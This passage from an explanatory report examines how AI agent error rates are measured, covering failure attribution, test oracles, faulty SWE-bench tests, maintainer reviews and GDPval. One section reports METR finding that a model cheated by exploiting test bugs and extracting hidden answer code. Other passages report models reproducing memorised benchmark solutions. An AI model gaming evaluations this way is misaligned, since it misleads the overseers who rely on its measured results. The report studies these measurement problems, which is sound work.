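These figures imply a minimum error rate for any system that tries to reproduce such judgments. Suppose a program decides whether each of these steps led to the failure, and researchers score it against one of the three specialists at random. Its best strategy is to follow the majority, which is wrong a third of the time on steps where the specialists split, so its minimum error rate is about 28%. That minimum would be lower if the score included steps that nobody marked. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, which better annotation could reduce.

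### Counting errors step by step

The formula a^m for the probability that a task with m steps succeeds treats each step as right or wrong by itself, but in open-ended work, whether a step is right usually depends on the plan. Two analysts in an example from In and colleagues blame different steps for the same failure because one expects the agents to search the web first, while the other accepts a plan that starts with code.

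Some mistakes do no lasting harm because the agent repairs them. If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its steps but later repairs 80% of those mistakes, only 1% of steps do lasting harm. A 100-step task would then succeed about 37% of the time, rather than the 0.6% calculated from the 5% error rate.

Other failures require two mistakes. Suppose one step records the wrong date for the event and a later step skips the check that would have caught it. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that if a test changes one step and keeps the other mistake in place, each step appears fully responsible, so their shares of the blame add up to about 200%. If the test also lets the other step vary, and that step usually goes right, neither mistake seems to matter.

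Shah's solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It averages a step's effect over every order in which the mistakes could enter an otherwise correct run. If a run fails only when two mistakes are both present, whichever enters second causes the failure. Each is second in half the orders, so each gets half the responsibility. In a simulation with a known answer, the method gave shares of 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and about zero to an irrelevant one. Shah validated it only on artificial examples like this one.

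### The search for a decisive step

Developers who want to repair an agent often look for the one step that ruined a run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The paper defines an error as decisive if correcting it and the actions after it would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, the paper uses the earliest. Taken literally, this definition does not distinguish harmful mistakes from harmless ones, because a run whose later actions are all correct may succeed whether or not its first mistake was harmful.

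Three experts labelled the failures. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled those through discussion. The best automated method, which used GPT-4o, found the labelled step 14.2% of the time. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that this is an average over four test conditions. Random guessing would have averaged 11.6%. Later methods have reached a published accuracy of 51.6% on the failures of automatically designed systems, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). But these scores measure how well a method predicts the annotators' choice, and it is not clear that each failure has a single decisive step.

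Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced the annotators' judgment with a measurement. They restarted an agent many times from intermediate points of a failed run and recorded how often it succeeded. They define the decisive step as the one where the success rate falls most.

These definitions can select different steps in the same run. Suppose the employee means revenue, but at step 2 the agent ranks customers by number of orders. At step 6 it opens last quarter's report, which ranks them by revenue, and ignores the difference. At step 8 it sends the invitations. If the agent retried step 6, it would often heed the report, but if it retried step 8, it would always send the invitations.

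| Definition of the decisive step | Step selected |
|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction would rescue the run (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 |
| Latest step at which a new choice by the agent could still rescue the run (Shah) | 6 |
| Earliest action that puts the goal out of reach (Naagarajan and Streif) | 8 |
| Largest fall in the chance of success (Shen and colleagues) | 2 or 6, depending on the agent |

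To see why the last row depends on the agent, suppose it has a 50% chance of ranking by revenue at step 2 and, if it ranks by number of orders, an 80% chance of correcting itself at step 6. Its chance of success is 90% at the start (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), 80% after the wrong ranking, and zero after it ignores the report at step 6. The error at step 2 lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, and the error at step 6 lowers it by 80. If the chance of correcting itself were only 20%, the transcript would be the same, but the three figures would be 60%, 20% and zero, and the larger drop would be at step 2 (40 points, compared with 20 at step 6).

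In 47 failed attempts to repair software, Shen and colleagues found 17 runs where a single drop accounted for at least half of the lost chance of success. In the other 30, the chance fell over several steps. They also asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the marked steps, the measured chance of success did not fall. The estimates could have missed small drops, since many of them rest on 16 restarts before and after the step. Still, the result suggests that a step can look like a mistake without greatly reducing the agent's chance of success.

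A failure may also have no decisive step, meaning an action that puts the goal out of reach. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed runs in which an agent served simulated airline and shop customers. In 530 of them, no action had done so, and in most of those runs the agent had stopped too early. Across other agents and benchmarks, the share of failures with a decisive step ranged from zero to 87%.

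Different corrections can also rescue the same run. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked 13 models to repair failed runs in an online shop's simulated back office by replacing one action, after which the original agent continued. One run had failed because of an inadequate email at step 43. Seven models wrote a replacement that led to success in all five continuations. Two others replaced the action at step 34 with an order lookup, which led to success in three of five continuations, compared with none when the agent repeated its original action there.

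Some evidence points the other way. In *TrajAudit* (2026), annotators looking for the earliest decisive error in coding runs reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports 0.64 on a similar scale for groups of agents. Both projects asked for one step per failure, while In and colleagues let their experts mark any number of steps and did not tell them what a correct run should look like. A shared rule for choosing one step makes agreement easier, but agreement on that step does not show that the others were sound. *ReCast* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest decisive error and warns that other steps may also contain errors.

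A count of decisive errors cannot provide an independent error rate per step, because every failed run has exactly one by definition. If 30 of 100 runs fail and each run has 50 steps, the result is 30 errors in 5,000 steps, or 0.6%, which is just the 30% failure rate divided by the 50 steps in each run.

### The oracle problem in software testing

Software engineers have debated a similar question for decades. They use the term "test oracle" for whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a function that checks for leap years. If it returns "false" for 1900, the tester can tell that this is correct only by knowing that 1900 was not a leap year. The oracle problem arises when nobody knows the correct output or finding it would take too much work.

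Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) is the classic treatment of the problem. Lecture slides by the research group COINSE list three kinds of non-testable program: those written to find an answer that nobody knows yet, those that produce too much output to check, and those whose testers misunderstand what the program should do. Agents can present all three difficulties. A research agent may look for an unknown answer, a coding agent may change more files than anyone will read, and a reviewer may misread the instruction in the same way as the agent.

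A tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one, according to Weyuker, whom the software-testing website DevelopSense quotes. For example, a cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so a result of 4.2 must be wrong. Testers can also compare several outputs of the same program. A list of the top twenty customers, for instance, should contain everyone on the list of the top ten. This check would catch some errors in the agent's arithmetic, but a system that always ranks by the wrong quantity would pass it.

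*Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) summarises a 2015 survey by Barr and colleagues as covering specified, derived and implicit oracles, as well as cases with no automated oracle. A specified oracle comes from a description of what the program should do, a derived one from other evidence such as earlier versions, and an implicit one from general expectations, such as that a program should not crash. For the customer list, the specification is ambiguous and implicit checks cannot decide between the rankings. Last quarter's report might serve as a derived oracle, but otherwise the employee has to judge which ranking is right.

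*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls oracles fallible tools that can miss a real error or raise a false alarm. If an agent's true error rate is 5%, and a reviewer misses 20% of its errors and rejects 10% of its good outputs, the measured rate is 13.5% (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1). An engineer who knows how often the reviewer makes each kind of mistake can correct the measured rate, but the correction assumes that a true rate exists.

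### Three views of what the number means

Many engineers would say that an error rate exists as soon as someone chooses an acceptance test. If the company defines "top" as revenue, the agent in the example has an error rate of 5%. Anyone who repeats the test should get about the same result, and a contract can refer to the rate, as the air traffic control contract did with its limit on outages. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) takes a similar approach. It calls the assumption of a single true oracle unreasonable because users may differ, but then assumes they agree in order to define its terms. People may mistake a statement about the test for a statement about users. The same agent would have an error rate of 95% if the company had defined "top" as number of orders.

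A critic could object that the rate has no meaning unless the user has a settled intention. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) reports the view that the end user is the only possible oracle. If that is right, there is no oracle yet when a manager has not decided how to rank customers, and there are two conflicting oracles when the sales director and the warehouse manager disagree. The objection is convincing about the choice of ranking, but not about the whole output. A list that includes a customer who has never ordered anything is wrong under either ranking, so researchers can still measure how often outputs fail under every plausible reading.

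On the remaining view, the error rate is defined only relative to a distribution of readings, which gives 41% for the customer list. Choosing one acceptance test is the special case that gives one reading all the weight. This approach shows how much of the rate comes from the instruction. Its main drawback is that it requires data on what users mean, and the rate changes with the group of users. It also does not cover the undecided manager, unless researchers wait to see what the manager decides.

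For someone considering redundant copies, the distribution of readings is the most useful basis for an error rate, as long as they keep the readings separate. Because the average error rate of 41% is below one half, putting it into the formula for independent errors gives the false prediction that a vote among very many copies would almost never fail. Using the separate rates of 5% and 95% gives the 40% failure rate found earlier. If nobody knows what share of users intends each reading, a researcher can still report the error rate under each plausible reading.

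### Measures that do not need one right answer

Researchers can also compare outputs instead of judging each one right or wrong. An employee who cannot define a good thank-you note may still easily choose the better of two. But a preference does not show whether either note is good enough to send. If one agent's notes win 70% of comparisons, they might all be excellent or all be unusable. An engineer also cannot use the 70% in a formula for the reliability of a long task, because it is not a probability of success.

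Majority preferences may also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose one manager ranks three notes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three managers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a majority vote can't pick a best note.

User acceptance is closer to an ordinary error rate. A company can record how often employees use an output, edit it or reject it. This works for plural correctness, and it can include people who decide what they want only after seeing a result. But users do not notice every problem. Suppose 60% of employees want a list ranked by revenue and 40% want it ranked by number of orders. If the agent always ranks by revenue and only half of the second group notice, 80% of employees will accept the list, although it is right for only 60%. An agent could also raise its acceptance rate by making its mistakes harder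 to notice.

Expected loss accounts for how serious errors are by replacing F(y, r), which is either 0 or 1, with the loss from giving output y to a user who means r. In the earlier example, where a wrong list wasted 60 minutes for employees who meant number of orders and 10 minutes for those who meant revenue, the revenue list had the lower error rate but four times the expected loss. Expected loss can also account for partly useful outputs. Calculating it still requires the share of users who mean each r, and someone has to estimate the losses, which is harder for a tactless note than for wasted time.

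The same idea can apply to individual steps, where the quantity at stake is the chance of finishing the task. Shen and colleagues used it to decide when an agent should abandon a run and start again. They calculated that the success rate on the affected tasks would rise from 44% to 57% if the agent restarted as soon as a fresh attempt had a clearly better chance than continuing, but would fall by 3 to 8 percentage points if it restarted at the mistakes marked by the four models. The calculation assumed that the measured signal would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. When they restarted 30 of the failed runs eight times each, 39% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued.

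## How benchmarks supply a right answer, and how often it is faulty

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Its designers choose an acceptance test for each task and discard tasks whose tests seem unfair. These choices let researchers calculate an error rate even if the work is open-ended, but the rate is only as accurate as the tests. Several groups have checked the tests in SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, and found many of them faulty.

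### How SWE-bench marks a repair

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects and later fixed. An agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code.

The tests come from the developers' own fix. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), some fail before the fix and pass after it, which indicates that the issue is solved. Others pass both before and after, which indicates that the edit has not broken anything else. The agent's edit must pass both groups, and the agent is not shown the tests.

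One task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The agent must first decide whether this is a bug. If so, it could make the setting work, remove it, or keep it and warn users that it has no effect. The developers chose the warning after a discussion that the agent cannot see. The test therefore requires a warning whose text matches theirs, including the version in which the setting will be removed.

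An agent would fail the test if it made the setting work or if it worded the warning differently. The issue is ambiguous, and even under the developers' reading, many wordings would be acceptable, but the test allows only one. Running more copies of the agent would be very unlikely to produce that wording.

### Discarding unfair tasks

To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers, who screened 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on the extent to which the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and discarded any task that scored 2 or more on either measure or had another major problem.

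The process flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of tasks in total, so at least 31.1% must have been flagged for both (38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3).

These shares are probably too high, because a single developer's objection was enough to remove a task. If each developer wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, the three together would flag 27% of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter was probably too strict but preferred to be confident about the tasks that remained.

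The resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks. The best score for OpenAI's model GPT-4o was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come only from keeping easier tasks. Some users of the benchmark discard a few more tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports scores on the 484 tasks that the research organisation has validated on its own systems.

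Discarding tasks makes the score fairer but less representative of real work. People wrote the vague issues during their ordinary work, and developers still resolved them, often by discussing them. A score on the remaining tasks indicates how agents perform when the instruction is fairly clear, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to make the issues vague to study clarification.

### Two later audits

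Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

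They found serious faults in at least 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for features that the issue did not mention, and the other seven had various problems.

The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. There may be more, because the audit left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, and most tests that accept wrong solutions would belong to those tasks.

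OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. The next day, a forum post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from that benchmark. The most common problem was that the tests barely checked the feature the agent had to build. The post relies on Anthropic's model Claude to analyze individual tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a review by several engineers.

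In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some faults may have gone unnoticed.

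The best models by then scored 80.3% on the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so at least ten percentage points of the best score must have come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests that an incomplete solution can pass, and models may have seen the solutions to others.

The faults are also relevant to the clarification experiments by Pu and colleagues and by Gulati and colleagues, which used SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Choosing only tasks that every reference model had solved at least once excludes tests that nothing can pass, but not tests that are too lenient.

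### Whether the instruction or the test is at fault

The table lists the main defects separately. The example of a lenient test comes from the forum post, and the example of a contradiction comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, a news report on the second audit. The other examples are from OpenAI.

| Defect | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
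| Vague instruction | A user asks about a setting that has no effect | A reasonable repair may fail |
| Over-strict test | The tests need a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentions | Correct repairs fail |
| Test of unmentioned work | The issue describes one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three | Correct repairs fail |
| Lenient test | Users should be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supply one | Incomplete repairs pass |
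| Contradiction | The instruction asks for one space, but the test expects two | Repairs that follow the instruction fail |

A test can even require code to contain a bug. The forum post describes a program in which the condition "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of". The developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests, so an agent that correctly implements the condition fails them.

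The third defect in the table could count as a fault in either the test or the instruction. OpenAI called it a "wide test" in February and an "underspecified prompt" in July. A designer could fix it by removing the extra checks or by adding the missing requirements to the instruction. In the mathematical example, the test seems to be at fault, because the developers had fixed three separate issues together and the agent received only one of them.

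SWE-Bench Pro's designers added requirements to their instructions, but according to the forum post, these often include details of the original solution that no test checks. The 64-page specification in the UCLA experiment similarly prescribed many of the algorithms.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

The audits mainly looked for tests that reject good work. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, studied tests that accept bad work. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for three SWE-bench projects, along with 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them who or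 what had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were as likely to reject a sound patch from a model as one from a person.

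Some of the rejected patches did not solve the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

The tests seldom rejected a patch that the maintainers wanted. This happened in only one of METR's 27 issues where maintainers saw patches that had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests far more often, but it concentrated on tasks that o3 kept failing. METR's 27 issues were not a random sample, and maintainers can also reject a patch for reasons unrelated to test fairness.

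METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a person would need. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it does not measure how long the model can keep running. To estimate it, researchers fit a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths t:

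P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

Here β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the probability of success is one half, so T is the time horizon.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
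| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. The exact values are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to determine the curve precisely. METR is confident only in the large gap between the two columns.

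### Three time horizons for one model

Even with automatic tests, someone has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

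| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these values a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks most useful for estimating a long horizon. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do without cheating, while counting it as success gives credit for work the task was not meant to reward.

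The first rule seems the most suitable for someone deciding whether to deploy the model, since a user who asks for a working program would not normally accept a copied answer key. But the resulting figure still depends on how the tasks are worded. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Expert preference instead of a right answer

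*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses expert comparisons, so it needs no single right answer. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. For 220 of these, experts in the occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

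To measure how far experts agreed, the researchers gave each judgment a score H of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts judging the same work,

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The experts agreed 71% of the time. Two people who decided by coin toss and never declared a tie would agree 50% of the time, so the experts shared a standard only to a limited extent. Agreement was higher for weaker models, partly because agreement is easier when one side usually wins. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two judges who each picked it at random that often would agree 78% of the time.

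An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It did less well on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used AI judges on GDPval tasks, such as preparing a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. Three small models from different companies gave the same verdict in 72% to 77% of cases. These figures give no partial credit for ties, so they are not directly comparable with the experts' 71%. The judges may also share preferences that human experts do not, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of which work is better.

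Other experts reviewed cases that GPT-5 had lost to a human. In about 29% of their ratings, they judged its work unfit for use, including about 3% in which they judged it harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23%, they preferred GPT-5's work. In most of the rest, they found it acceptable but weaker than the human's. Counting every loss as an error would therefore greatly overstate how often the model's work was unusable.

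Preference judgments also require clear instructions. GDPval tasks went through an average of five human reviews each, yet experts still rated about 8% of them as underspecified. In a separate test, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, and GPT-5 performed worse because it had trouble working out the missing context.

### Ranking systems with faulty tests

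Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a faulty test may still show which of two systems is better. METR itself does not object to using benchmarks for such comparisons. Suppose the tests reject a share α of correct outputs and accept a share β of wrong ones. A system with a true success rate of s then has a measured rate of

m = s(1 − α) + (1 − s)β = β + s(1 − α − β)

If α + β is less than 1, a higher s always gives a higher m. With α at 20% and β at 10%, for example, systems with true success rates of 90% and 80% would score 73% and 66%, which keeps them in the right order but narrows the gap from 10 points to 7.

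Some evidence suggests that SWE-bench results do follow a common scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* fits a model to 67,000 results from 134 systems, with one number for each system's ability and one for each task's difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On results left out of the fitting, the model assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. But much of this accuracy may come from large differences in difficulty between tasks. The model assigns a high difficulty to an unfair task that defeats almost every system, and a high ability to a system that has memorised solutions.

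The defence assumes that α and β are the same for every system, so memorised solutions are a serious problem for it. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some original fixes or details of the task descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned the release in which the developers had introduced it.

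A small difference in exposure to solutions can reverse a ranking. If 16.4% of tasks are faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified, a system that solves 85% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones scores 71%. Another system that solves 82% of the sound tasks, but has seen enough solutions to pass half of the faulty ones, scores 77%.

Rankings can also change when evaluators replace a benchmark. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. The replacement may also be faulty, so the change does not establish which ranking was right.

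Small gaps near the top of a benchmark are especially hard to interpret. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified is a gain of 30 tasks, fewer than the 82 that OpenAI found to be faulty.

### From a benchmark score to a reliability estimate

To calculate how many redundant copies a task needs, an engineer needs an absolute error rate, which a correct ranking does not provide. Long tasks magnify any mistake in that rate. In the table, over-strict tests reject every output on 4% of steps, and lenient tests miss 80% of errors. The predictions use the measured rate, and all the figures assume that copies err independently.

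| | Over-strict tests | Lenient tests |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate per step | 1% | 5% |
| Measured error rate | 5% | 1% |
| 100 steps, one copy: predicted success | 0.6% | 37% |
| 100 steps, one copy: actual success | 37% | 0.6% |
| 100 steps, five copies: predicted success | 89% | 99.9% |
| 100 steps, five copies: actual success | 99.9% | 89% |

Over-strict tests would lead the engineer to run extra copies that the task may not need. The engineer might run only one copy if the tests are lenient, then find that it almost never finishes the task.

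Voting begins to help only when a system succeeds more than half the time, and whether it seems to do so can also depend on how success is judged. On a SWE-bench task that would take a person 20 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be expected to succeed more than half the time when judged by the automatic tests, but less than half when judged by the maintainers.

Even an accurate average score would not show how much voting helps if, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, some tasks are harder than others. A majority vote of five would raise an agent with an 80% chance on every task to 94%, but would not help an agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. To tell these two agents apart, researchers need repeated attempts at each task, like the 64 that OpenAI made with o3. But every attempt fails both when a test rejects all correct solutions and when every copy misreads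 the task, so someone still has to examine the task itself.
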